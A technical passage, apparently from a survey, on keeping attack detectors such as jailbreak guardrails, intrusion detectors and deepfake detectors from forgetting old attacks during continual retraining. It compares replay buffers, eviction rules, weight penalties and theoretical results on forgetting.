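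1. Make a trial update on the new batch alone, which gives temporary parameters $\theta^v$.
2. Draw a random set of candidates from the buffer, 50 in most of the experiments.
3. Calculate how much the trial update raised the loss on each candidate: $s(x) = \ell(x; \theta^v) - \ell(x; \theta)$.
4. Keep the candidates with the largest increases, usually 10.
5. Discard the trial update, and train the original parameters on the new batch and the chosen examples together.

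For a small step, $s(x)$ is approximately $-\eta\, g_x \cdot g_{\text{new}}$, so the method searches for the stored examples with the most negative inner product $g_x \cdot g_{\text{new}}$.

Aljundi and colleagues tested it on images that arrived in a single pass, mostly with new classes at each stage. The table gives final accuracy and, in brackets, average forgetting in percentage points.

| Images | Stored per class | No replay | Uniform replay | Most harmed |
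|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new classes at each stage | 50 | 19.0% (97.8) | 82.1% (15.0) | 87.6% (7.0) |
| CIFAR-10, new classes at each stage | 20 | 18.4% (85.4) | 27.5% (50.5) | 29.8% (50.2) |
| CIFAR-10, new classes at each stage | 100 | 18.4% (85.4) | 41.3% (23.3) | 47.6% (17.4) |
| Digits with rearranged pixels, same classes | 50 | 64.6% (15.2) | 78.9% (3.8) | 80.1% (3.9) |

Uniform replay accounts for most of the improvement. Targeted selection adds more when the buffer is large enough to offer a real choice of examples. The setting in the last row is probably the closest to an attack detector, whose inputs change while its two labels stay the same. Forgetting was much milder in that setting to begin with, and targeted selection didn't reduce it further.

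Targeted selection could also favour mislabelled examples, because step 4 selects examples whose loss rises steeply, and Millunzi and colleagues found the same steep rise on mislabelled examples.

### Replaying the old detector's outputs

Dark experience replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores what the model produced for an example and trains later versions to reproduce it:

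1. When an example enters the buffer, store it with the model's raw outputs $z$, the numbers from which it calculates its probabilities.
2. At each later step, draw stored examples and run the current model on them to get its outputs $h_\theta(x)$.
3. Train on the new batch with an added penalty for any difference from the stored outputs:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } \lVert h_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

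A stored output carries more information than a label because it also records the earlier detector's confidence that the prompt was an attack. A common variant trains on both the stored outputs and the stored labels.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that penalising changes in a language model's output probabilities on replay data led to the least forgetting, though ordinary training on the same data did only slightly worse. The penalty worked even when the model had generated the replay data itself. In *ContiGuard* (2026), Kang, Miao and colleagues use a related method to update a detector of toxic messages, whose writers keep finding new ways to disguise them, such as spelling "idiot" as "id10t". They align the internal features of the old and new detectors on stored messages.

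This method is poorly suited to a review window, because the stored outputs would train the new detector to repeat the old one's mistakes. A developer could apply the penalty to the anchor set, where the old outputs are mostly right, and use correct labels for the hard cases.

### Weight penalties, adapters and a comparison on network intrusions

A detector can also resist forgetting without storing any examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data:

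$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{*}$ is the value of parameter $j$ before the update, and $F_j$ estimates how sensitive the model's earlier predictions were to that parameter. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty in a detector of malicious instructions that spread between language-model agents. The penalty requires no archive of users' messages, but it only discourages changes to parameter values and doesn't test whether the detector still catches a particular attack.

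*Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection* (Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma, 2023) compares penalties and replay on several collections of network traffic. The table shows the ROC-AUC for three of these collections. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | CICIDS-2017 | CICIDS-2018 | AnoShift |
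|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.608 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| Synaptic intelligence, a similar penalty | 0.868 | 0.744 | 0.631 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.991 | 0.502 | 0.902 |
| Most-harmed replay, randomly filled buffer | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| Most-harmed replay, class-balanced buffer | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.934 |
| Class-balanced replay without harm scores | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Gradient episodic memory stores examples from each earlier task and restricts each update to directions that don't conflict with the gradients for those examples. It requires the boundaries between tasks to be marked, and live traffic has no such markers.

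Penalties did much worse than class-balanced replay on these three collections, although on an easier one, CTU-13, EWC matched it at 0.999. In the last three rows, replaying the most harmed examples was no better than guessing on CICIDS-2018 when the buffer was filled at random, but nearly perfect when the buffer balanced the classes. With a balanced buffer, targeting the most harmed examples did not improve results on any of the seven traffic collections. For intrusion detectors, the buffer's contents seem to matter far more than how the update picks from them.

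Targeting also slows training, since the trial updates took 31–45% of training time on the traffic data. Amalapuram and colleagues replaced most of them with random changes to the parameters, drawn from a distribution fitted during the first task. This cut training time by 12–40% with almost no effect on accuracy. Because the random changes don't depend on the incoming batch, this result is another reason to doubt that predicting the harm from each batch contributed much here.

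Adapters restrict an update differently, by keeping the original parameters fixed and training only a small set of added ones. In the common low-rank form, a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, the update trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Such updates helped Yang and colleagues' guardrail on ordinary prompts, but an adapter can affect the detector's output on any input, so training on a new example can still undo what the detector learned from an old one. Developers may therefore need to combine adapters with replay.

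### Continuing or restarting

A developer can continue training the detector from its current parameters or retrain a base model on a chosen set of data. Continuing takes less compute because the detector already handles most inputs. It also preserves some of what the detector learned from attack examples that have left the buffer. But it also carries the effects of earlier wrong labels into every later version, even after those labels are gone.

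Restarting removes those effects if the developer has also removed the bad examples, so it is useful for reversing an update. But it also discards anything learned in earlier updates that is not in the base model or the training set. In the running example, a restart on the buffer alone would use about 500 attacks, all from the past ten weeks. Sangfor avoids this problem by keeping data from every round. A review window therefore suits continued training better than restarting, unless the developer also has an archive or a large anchor set.

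Retraining from scratch with a small but representative store of past examples can work surprisingly well. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Prabhu and colleagues, in which training from scratch on stored samples and the latest task's data outperformed many methods designed to prevent forgetting. A store of only hard cases is not representative, because it leaves out most of the ordinary inputs a detector must classify.

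### Loss of plasticity

Long training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, even when it still performs well on old data. This is called loss of plasticity, and one cause is inactive neurons. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero when its combined input is negative. If that happens for every example, the neuron's gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. The network then has fewer working neurons for learning the next attack.

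Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, report a decline of this kind in attack detectors for a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic arm. Like a review window, their set-up retrains the detector each round on the cases it has just misclassified. It also replays stored examples, chosen to represent the training data rather than for being recent or hard. Performance improved steadily at first and then deteriorated significantly.

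Their remedy is continual backpropagation, which works as follows:

1. Keep a running average of the size of each neuron's output, as an estimate of its usefulness.
2. Count the inactive neurons in each layer, and trigger a replacement when the count has built up enough. This happens about once in hundreds of updates.
3. Give the least useful neuron new random input weights and set its output weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately disturb the detector.

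The full system combined these resets with stored examples and a penalty for doing better on one class than on the other. It reached the stopping criterion after 68 recorded runs on the chemical plant, compared with 224 for plain retraining, and after 115 runs on the robotic arm, compared with 156.

On the chemical plant, stored examples alone helped at first, but the detector later failed to learn from new data and its accuracy fell considerably. Adding neuron resets to the stored examples barely changed the accuracy curve, but adding the class penalty briefly raised accuracy above the full system's peak. If inactive neurons had been the main problem, the resets should have helped more. Class imbalance may explain much of the drop in accuracy, so the drop is fairly weak evidence that detectors lose plasticity.

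Replay cannot reactivate a neuron that is inactive on every example, old or new. *Forget Forgetting* found that replay can also slow learning in a healthy network by giving old data more weight. Lowering $\lambda$ corrects this slowdown but has no effect on inactive neurons.

Restarting the detector should help with inactive neurons, because it discards any damage built up over successive updates. Hu and colleagues' tests of the separate components didn't include a restarted detector, so they don't show how large the benefit would be. In the running example, a year of updates is only 10,400 training steps, so the problem might take a long time to appear. A developer could check for it by training a fresh copy on the same data and comparing how well it and the updated detector learn the newest attacks.

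### When replay increases forgetting

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replay can make forgetting worse, even under conditions that should favour replay. They assume a linear regression model with more parameters than any one task can determine, noise-free data, and one set of parameters that fits every task perfectly. The model trains on each task until its error is zero, and ends at the solution closest to where it started.

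Their worst case needs only three examples. The first task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains $x_3$. The vectors $x_1$ and $x_3$ are perpendicular, while $x_2$ overlaps with both. Training moves a linear model's parameters only along the examples it trains on, so training on $x_3$ causes an error on $x_2$ but none on $x_1$. If the second task also replays $x_2$, training corrects that error by moving the parameters partly along $x_2$, which creates an error on $x_1$.

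As an invented example, let $x_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $x_2 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71)$ and $x_3 = (0, 1, 0)$, and suppose the model must raise its prediction for $x_3$ by 1.

| Training on the second task | Error on $x_1$ | Error on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ only | 0 | 0.50 |
| $x_3$ with $x_2$ replayed | 0.33 | 0 |
| $x_3$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ replayed | 0 | 0 |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common, replaying $x_2$ is worthwhile, but if $x_1$ is three times as common, replaying $x_2$ raises the total squared error from 0.25 to 0.33. In the theorem, $x_1$ occurs in every task but the last and $x_2$ in only one. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but it does not if $x_2$ is replayed.

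A review window could produce a similar pattern if the buffer contained a rare hard case ($x_2$) but left out a common attack that the detector already handles well ($x_1$). This is a reason to use an anchor set that includes well-known attacks as well as ordinary benign inputs.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. They prove that replay is harmless if there would be no forgetting without it. It is also harmless on average, over random choices of the true solution, if the two tasks differ enough. Replay is therefore more likely to increase forgetting when the tasks are similar.

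Their experiments with small neural networks showed the same effect in milder form. One network learned to tell the digit 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two old images caused a small but real increase in forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When the tasks were 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7, replay helped throughout. A buffer of 1,000 cases is far larger than the ones that increased forgetting, but a new attack family with only two or three stored examples might be closer to the conditions in these experiments.

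### When even full replay forgets

A bigger buffer does not always prevent forgetting. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) prove that a model can forget an earlier task almost completely even under full replay, where it keeps all past data and trains on all of it at every stage. Test accuracy on the earlier task can fall close to 50% in binary classification.

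In their model, each input has one part containing a feature that indicates the label and another containing random noise. Each task has its own feature, which may resemble those of other tasks. For a detector, the feature might be the wording that makes a jailbreak work, and the noise might be the names and formatting around it. The network can lower its training loss by learning the feature or by memorising the noise in individual examples, but memorised noise doesn't help it classify new inputs.

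Which of the two dominates for task $k$, after training on $m$ tasks, depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\, A_{(p,k)}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the feature in task $p$, $A_{(p,k)}$ is its similarity to the feature of task $k$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The cubes are specific to the network in the analysis. If the ratio is high enough, the network continues to recognise task $k$. In a lower range, the network can learn the task at first and then lose it as noise from later tasks accumulates. A task that the network failed to learn can also become learnable when later tasks with similar features add to the signal.

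Ding and colleagues illustrate forgetting with three artificial tasks whose features are weak and almost unrelated. The network learned the first task and then forgot it, despite full replay. When they made the features more similar, the later tasks reinforced the first and reduced forgetting. They also found that learning the tasks with the strongest features first helps with tasks whose features are weaker. A defender can't choose the order in which attacks arrive, but restarting training would give some control over the order in which the detector learns them.

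The result rests on narrow assumptions. The network has two layers and cubes its internal values, every task has the same number of examples, and the noise is unrelated to any feature. The sample size and network width must also be small relative to the number of input dimensions. The network starts from random weights, whereas a guardrail built on a pre-trained language model starts with useful features. The result doesn't imply that full replay will fail for such a guardrail, and full retraining has worked well in the malware and jailbreak studies. It does suggest that the attacks most at risk are those with a faint signature that few other attacks share. Replaying the same few examples of such an attack more often might only help the detector memorise their noise, while new examples with different surroundings would make the shared feature easier to learn.

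## What a full buffer discards and what the detector forgets

A full buffer must discard an old case to store a new one. The eviction rule therefore determines which past attacks can still be replayed, and the detector is most likely to forget the rest.

### Eviction rules

The simplest rule is oldest out, which gives a review window:

1. If there is a free place, store the new case in it.
2. If not, delete the case that entered first and store the new one.

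How long a case stays in the buffer depends only on how fast new cases arrive. In the running example, a case stays for ten weeks. A surge of new attacks shortens that time, as does an attacker who submits hard cases in bulk.

Reservoir sampling instead keeps a random sample of every case admitted so far. For a buffer with capacity $M$, it handles the $N$th case as follows:

1. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, store the case.
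2. Otherwise, draw a random whole number between 1 and $N$.
3. If the number is $M$ or lower, delete the case in that position and put the new one there. If it is higher, discard the new case.

The new case enters with probability $M/N$. An earlier case was in the buffer with probability $M/(N-1)$, and it survives this step with probability $1 - 1/N$, so its chance of still being there is

$$\frac{M}{N-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)=\frac{M}{N}$$

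The first case and the latest one are therefore equally likely to be in the buffer.

Class-balanced quotas reserve an equal number of places for each class:

1. Divide $M$ by the number of classes seen so far to get the quota.
2. If the new case's class is below its quota, store the case and delete a random one from a class that is above its quota.
3. If the class is at its quota, treat its places as a small reservoir, so that the new case may replace another from the same class.

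Every quota shrinks when a new class appears. If the only classes are "attack" and "benign", the quotas keep the buffer half attacks and half benign examples, but they don't stop one attack family from crowding out another. Quotas can protect families only if each attack has a family label, and a new kind of jailbreak won't have one until somebody identifies it.

### The running example at week 50

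By the end of week 50, the detector in the running example has produced 5,000 hard cases for a buffer that holds 1,000. Suppose the 50 attacks among the first week's cases all belonged to one family, which never came back. Under oldest out, the buffer holds only cases from weeks 41 to 50, so none from that family. A reservoir keeps each case with probability 1,000/5,000, or 20%, so it holds ten of the 50 on average (between five and 15 about 95% of the time).

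In return, the reservoir holds fewer recent cases. The newest week fills only 2% of it, compared with 10% of the oldest-out buffer. If each update uses every stored case 10 times, it uses the newest week's cases 1,000 times in total under oldest out and 200 times under reservoir sampling. Oldest out therefore favours plasticity, and the reservoir favours stability.

A developer could also split the buffer in half. One half holds the latest 500 cases, and each case that leaves it goes through reservoir sampling for a place in the other half. By week 50, 4,500 cases have gone through the sampling, and the reservoir half holds 500 of them, or one in nine.

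| At the end of week 50 | Oldest out | Reservoir | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left from the week-1 family of 50 | 0 | 10 on average | 5.6 on average |
| Chance that a week-1 family of five cases has vanished | 100% | 33% | 55% |
| Newest week's share of the buffer | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Cases left from weeks 41–45 | 500 | 100 on average | 56 on average |

The divided buffer gives the newest week as much room as the oldest-out rule does and still keeps some of the old family. Cases between six and ten weeks old lose the most room. Small families remain at risk under both rules that use a reservoir, because random sampling can easily miss every case in the family of five. Equal quotas for 20 attack families would give each family 25 of the 500 attack places. The buffer would then keep all five cases, but a large new family could never fill more than 25 places.

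A reservoir also loses old cases, but more slowly. By week 100 it would hold five cases from the old family on average, and the newest week's cases would fill only 1% of it. A developer can offset that small share by training on all the new hard cases once before sampling them for the reservoir.

These calculations cover only the buffer's contents. Experiments are needed to measure how much a detector forgets when its buffer holds ten old cases, or none.

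### Buffer rules and sizes for deepfake detectors

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared several buffers on detectors of AI-generated images. Their benchmark covers 36 image generators in order of release, from 2017 to 2024. Each update adds four generators, with 16,000 generated and 16,000 real images. After each update, they test the detector on all the generators so far, including the newest, and separately on the next four, which it has never seen.

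They tried class-balanced buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 images, with equal room for each generator. A third buffer, with no fixed capacity, followed what they call a harmonic schedule. It keeps all of a generator's images at first, then half, then a third, and so on. The table gives the ROC-AUC for two of the four networks in the study, averaged over all updates and three runs, and the amount of training required relative to full retraining.

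| Past images in each update | Large network, past generators | Large network, next generators | Small network, past generators | Small network, next generators | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 94.6% | 92.0% | 85.1% | 100% |
| None | 96.2% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 80.3% | 23% |
| 10,000, balanced | 98.1% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 30% |
| 20,000, balanced | 98.6% | 92.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 36% |
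| Harmonic schedule | 98.7% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 83.4% | 43% |

DINOv2, the large network, lost 3.1 points on past generators when trained only on new ones, and ResNet-50, the small network, lost 9.9. The 10,000-image buffer recovered about 63% of DINOv2's loss and 47% of ResNet-50's. Doubling the buffer recovered only another 0.4 points for DINOv2 and 0.7 for ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 gain is smaller than the variation between runs. At the last update, the smaller buffer had room for about 310 images from each of 32 earlier generators, so a few hundred images per generator seem to prevent much of the forgetting.

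The harmonic schedule scored highest on both networks, and Pellegrini and colleagues recommend it. They argue that old generators should get less weight over time because they become obsolete and their images are easier to recognise, but obsolete generators are still available to anyone who wants to use them. The harmonic buffer's advantage could also come from its size rather than its schedule. The reported figures imply that it held about 43,000 images by the last update, more than twice as many as the larger balanced buffer.

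Replaying old images also improved detection of future generators, by 0.7 points on the large network with the 10,000-image buffer and 1.1 with the 20,000-image one. On another large network, ViT-L CLIP, a 10,000-image buffer raised the score on the next generators from 89.2% to 92.0%, about the same as full retraining. The effect was negligible on a fourth network, EfficientNet-B0. Newer generators often leave traces similar to those of older ones, so examples of past attacks can help a detector recognise unseen ones. Stability and plasticity therefore don't always conflict in the detector, even though old examples take up buffer space that new ones could use.

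When the large network restarted from its original parameters at each update and trained on all past data, it scored 97.8% on past generators and 91.2% on the next ones, worse than a network that continued training with a 10,000-image buffer. The restarted network may have had too little training, since each update made only one pass over the data. In a separate experiment, more passes raised the scores of all four networks.

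ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so these figures don't show how many images it would misclassify. The benchmark also contains only entirely synthetic images, so it doesn't cover real photographs with an altered face or background.

### Network intrusions and the effect of benign traffic

Forgetting was much more severe in the intrusion detector of Ariffin and colleagues, which learned new attack classes at each of four updates. They used benign traffic and seven attack classes from CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. In most earlier studies of this kind, benign traffic appears only in the first update. Real networks always carry benign traffic, so Ariffin and colleagues also ran a version in which it appears in every update.

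The table shows results on all eight classes after the last update. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign traffic.

| Method | Accuracy, benign traffic in first update only | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, benign traffic in every update | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on everything at once | 99.97% | 0.998 | 99.55% | 0.980 |
| Fine-tuning on new data | 0.52% | 0.001 | 77.1% | 0.354 |
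| EWC | 3.2% | 0.035 | 77.0% | 0.349 |
| Learning without forgetting | 7.0% | 0.123 | 78.3% | 0.583 |
| iCaRL | 87.7% | 0.545 | 94.7% | 0.724 |
| Replay of 1% of each class | 99.5% | 0.935 | 99.8% | 0.964 |
| Replay of 10% of each class | 99.94% | 0.995 | 99.89% | 0.996 |

Learning without Forgetting stores no examples and trains the new detector to match the old one's outputs on new data. iCaRL stores 2,000 examples and assigns each input to the class whose stored examples it most resembles on average.

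When the fine-tuned detector saw benign traffic only at the start, its accuracy was 0.52%, which is exactly the last two attack classes' share of the test set. It had evidently forgotten everything else, including benign traffic. When every update included benign traffic, accuracy was 77.1%, which is the sum of that 0.52% and the 76.6% of the test set that is benign. Regular benign examples therefore preserved the detector's knowledge of benign traffic but almost none of its knowledge of the older attacks.

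Accuracy alone overstates how much of the problem benign traffic solves. Ariffin and colleagues found the same pattern with three other networks, where including benign traffic in every update raised the average accuracy of fine-tuning from about 3% to 77% but barely changed the results with replay. For a review window, an anchor set of benign inputs should therefore limit false alarms, but it can't be expected to preserve the detector's ability to recognize attacks that have left the window.

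A small amount of replay recovered most of the loss. The buffer was class-balanced in that it kept the same percentage of each class, so at 1% it held about 5,200 benign flows (records of single network connections) but only about 62 flows from an attack called DoS GoldenEye. A version that replayed classes in proportion to their frequency did about as well. The results also depend on the stored data being sound, because corrupting the same buffer could make the detector useless.

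CICIDS2017 is a limited test. Its attacks date from 2017, and other researchers have found mislabelled flows in it. Its classes also seem easy to separate, since training on all the data gives near-perfect scores. Ariffin and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed and only four updates, and they note that this kind of buffer may not cope with a much longer series of updates.

The macro-F1 is not reliable to three decimal places, because two test flows determine an eighth of it. They are the only test flows from the Heartbleed attack, which has just 11 flows in the whole collection, and missing both would lower the macro-F1 by 0.125. This sensitivity may explain why, in the version with benign traffic only at the start, replaying 5% of each class gave a lower macro-F1 (0.928) than replaying 1% (0.935).

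The tests also required the detector to name the type of attack. A detector that mistakes one attack for another still raises an alarm, so a classifier with only two labels might forget less in practice.

### When a forgotten attack returns

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) studies a detector with two labels and an attacker who returns to earlier methods. The detector monitors an optical network, which carries data as light through glass fibres. An attacker can disrupt the network by adding a jamming signal or by squeezing a fibre to disturb the light's polarization. The dataset comes from a laboratory network and covers three attacks, each at two strengths. It contains 1,440 readings for each of these six conditions and 1,440 for normal operation.

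The detector is a small neural network that receives readings in batches of 100 and makes one short update on each batch. For 200 batches, all the attacks are of one type, with 15 attack readings for every 100 normal ones. The attacker then switches to another type. After all six types have appeared, the sequence repeats. Knapińska and Furdek averaged the results over 100 random orders of the attack types.

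A detector that was never updated still recognised its original attack when that attack returned, but it couldn't detect the new types. The updated detector learned each new type, but its accuracy dropped again when an old type came back, whether that type had been absent for a long or a short time. Each change of attack tended to cause a smaller drop than the one before, so the updated detector retained something.

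Their remedy changes the data in an update when accuracy has fallen:

1. Once a batch of 100 labelled readings is complete, calculate the detector's accuracy on it.
2. If accuracy is at least 90%, update on the batch as it is.
3. If it is lower, count the attack readings, $n$.
4. Remove $50 - n$ random benign readings from the batch and replace them with attack readings from an archive.
5. Update on the balanced batch, then move the new readings to the archive.

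With 13 attacks in a batch, the method would add 37 old ones. These should be of the same type, and Knapińska and Furdek suggest finding them by comparing the new readings with those in the archive.

After a change of attack, balancing restored the detector's usual accuracy an average of 13.5 batches, or 1,350 readings, sooner than updating on unbalanced data. It also made the results depend less on the order of the attacks. Adding a second layer to the network instead took 127 batches to reach its median accuracy, compared with 119 for balancing. But the deeper network was 13 batches faster to reach 95%, so neither method was clearly better. Combining them gave the largest improvement, cutting the deeper network's time to reach 95% by 37%, or by 57% when the first layer stayed fixed.

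Balancing shortens the relearning but doesn't prevent the forgetting. The method responds only after the detector has missed returning attacks and somebody has labeled them. It also needs an archive that goes back further than a review window, and this archive has no stated size limit.

The experiments used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign readings passed. In the running example, one input in a thousand is an attack, so a detector that passed every input, including the attacks, would still have an ordinary accuracy of 99.9%, and a 90% threshold on ordinary accuracy would not trigger the remedy.

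The experiment probably makes relearning look easier than it would be on a live network. The full sequence contains 240,000 readings drawn from a dataset of about 10,000, so the same readings recur many times and a returning attack is unchanged. A real attacker might come back with different equipment or a modified signal, and archived readings would then help less.

### Replaying the method instead of the examples

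For some attacks, a developer can save the attack method and generate new examples when needed. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers, not attack detectors, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The attacks slightly alter an image so that the classifier mislabels it. To counter them, developers generate altered versions of training images and train the classifier to label them correctly.

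The classifiers learned to withstand four kinds of alteration in turn: a small total change to the pixels, a slight spatial distortion, a small change to each pixel, and a shift in colour. Dai and colleagues compared three ways to update them. The first trains only on the newest attack. The second picks one known attack for each batch, favouring those with higher recent error. The third, which needs the most computation, generates every known attack for each image and trains on the most damaging one.

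On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the spatial distortion changed as follows.

| Latest attack learned | Newest attack only | One known attack per batch | Most damaging attack per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial distortion | 54.5% | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| Small change to each pixel | 11.2% | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Shift in colour | 3.9% | 44.8% | 57.5% |
| Total training time for the three updates | 7.5 hours | 7.0 hours | 18.1 hours |

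Without replay, the classifier lost nearly all its resistance to the distortion within two updates. Picking one known attack per batch preserved most of that resistance and took no more time than training on the newest attack. However, it slowed the learning of one new attack, with accuracy against small changes to each pixel reaching 33.4%, compared with 41.6% without replay. For the colour shift, the difference was only one point.

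Forgetting also depended on how similar the attacks were. Without replay, accuracy against the first attack, the small total change, fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after the classifier trained on the distortion. It rose to 70.5% after training on a similar attack that makes small changes to each pixel. Training on a new attack can therefore restore protection against a similar older one, so an eviction rule that accounted for attack families would not need to protect all of them equally.

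Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting with a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's raw outputs. They prove a bound on the difference between the average losses under two attacks:

$$L_1 - L_2 \le C\,(\bar d_1 + \bar d_2) + D$$

Here $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ are the average largest distances that the two attacks can move the outputs, $C$ is a constant, and $D$ accounts for the limited number of images sampled. If both distances are small, the classifier can't be much weaker against one attack than against the other. With the penalty in both the initial training and the updates, final accuracy against the distortion was 25.8% without replay and 58.5% with one known attack per batch. The penalty helped in both cases, but accuracy was still much higher with replay.

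A jailbreak detector could likewise store a template and insert different harmful requests at each update. One template would replace many stored prompts, and the variety would make individual examples harder to memorise. The method works only for attacks that someone can reproduce. A single prompt that an attacker wrote by hand, or a malware sample whose source code is unavailable, still needs a place in the buffer.

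### When old examples should go

Keeping old examples can also do harm. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025), Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues consider image classes whose appearance changes permanently. The stored images are then out of date, and replaying them pulls the classifier back towards the classes' old appearance.

Let $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ be the average gradients on old and new examples of a class, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the class's stored examples that are up to date. If new and replayed examples have equal weight, the combined gradient is

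$$G = G_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,G_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and two gradients of equal length in opposite directions, the sum is zero and training on that class makes no progress. With $\alpha = 1$, only $G_{\text{new}}$ remains. Adaptive Memory Realignment therefore replaces the outdated examples all at once:

1. When a known class reappears, run a fixed, pre-trained model on its stored examples and on the new ones.
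2. For each example, calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is high when the model is uncertain.
3. Compare the two sets of entropies with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
4. If the gap exceeds a threshold, delete every stored example of the class.
5. Fill the empty places with new examples of the class, then train on the buffer and the current data.

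Ashrafee and colleagues tested this by artificially altering images partway through training. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary replay. Full relearning retrains the classifier on a complete new set of labelled images for each class that changed.

| Images in buffer | Times classes changed | No adaptation | Old examples replaced | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Once | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
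| 500 | Twice | 29.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% |
| 5,000 | Once | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 | Twice | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Replacement did nearly as well as full relearning, or better, with far fewer new labels. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 500 stored images and two changes, accuracy there rose from 9.5% to 12.6%. With the larger buffer on CIFAR-10, the classifier scored higher after one change and replacement (73.9%) than when nothing changed (66.2%). Part of the benefit therefore probably came from repeating the altered classes late in training, rather than from deleting old examples.

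Reservoir sampling removes outdated examples very slowly. Ashrafee and colleagues calculate the rate by assuming that each new example replaces a given stored one with probability $1/M$. In standard reservoir sampling the probability is $1/N$, which is lower once the buffer is full, so removal is even slower than they calculate. In the running example, their formula implies that week 50's cases would remove about 9.5% of any outdated examples in the buffer. The true figure is 2%, and removing half of them would take almost another year. Oldest out removes them all within ten weeks without any test for drift, which is an advantage of a review window.

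Adaptive Memory Realignment doesn't transfer easily to attack detection. If the only classes are "attack" and "benign", a change in the attacks would make the method delete all 500 stored attacks, including those from families that had not changed. A review window could also cause false alarms in the drift test. It contains cases the detector found hard, which may well have higher entropy than ordinary traffic even if nothing has changed.

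The larger problem is the assumption that the old version of a class will not return. This can be true of benign traffic, for example when a company retires a piece of software, and old examples of that traffic can then be deleted safely. But an attacker can reuse an old attack at any time, as in the optical-network experiment, and its label stays correct even if nobody has used it for a year. If a new content rule makes stored labels wrong, relabelling the examples would train the detector on the new rule, whereas deleting them would only stop it from training on the old one.

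## Over-fitting to hard and adversarial examples

A buffer can keep the right attacks and still make the detector worse. The detector may memorise the stored examples without learning what makes them attacks. It may also get a wrong idea of what ordinary traffic looks like, because attacks are common in the buffer and most of the benign inputs there look suspicious. If one attacker sent most of the recent attacks, the detector may learn little beyond that attacker's habits.

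Each problem needs its own test. New examples of a stored attack can show whether the detector has memorised the stored ones. A random sample of traffic shows whether it misjudges what is ordinary, and attacks from a different source show whether it has become too specialised.

### Memorising the stored examples

In the running example, the detector trains on each stored case about 100 times before the case leaves the buffer. It can lower its loss on a jailbreak by learning an accidental detail, such as an odd character name, and then miss a prompt that uses the same trick with a different name.

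Kumari, Wang and colleagues, in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning* (2022), tried to reduce over-fitting in image classifiers by altering the stored images:

1. Make a trial update on the new images alone.
2. Choose some stored images, and pair each with the new image of a different class that lies closest to it in the embedding.
3. Change the stored image's pixels slightly, so that its embedding moves towards its partner's.
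4. Discard the trial update, and train on the new images, the stored images and the altered copies, which keep their original labels.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Images in buffer | Uniform replay | With altered copies | Most-harmed replay | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25.7% | 33.2% | 28.0% | 33.3% |
| 500 | 31.9% | 40.4% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 39.5% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

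The copies helped less with the largest buffer, as one would expect if they reduce memorisation. But they also train the classifier on examples near the border between old and new classes, which could explain the gains equally well. The method would be risky for jailbreaks because a small change to a prompt can remove the harmful request and make the label wrong, whereas an image keeps its subject after a small change.

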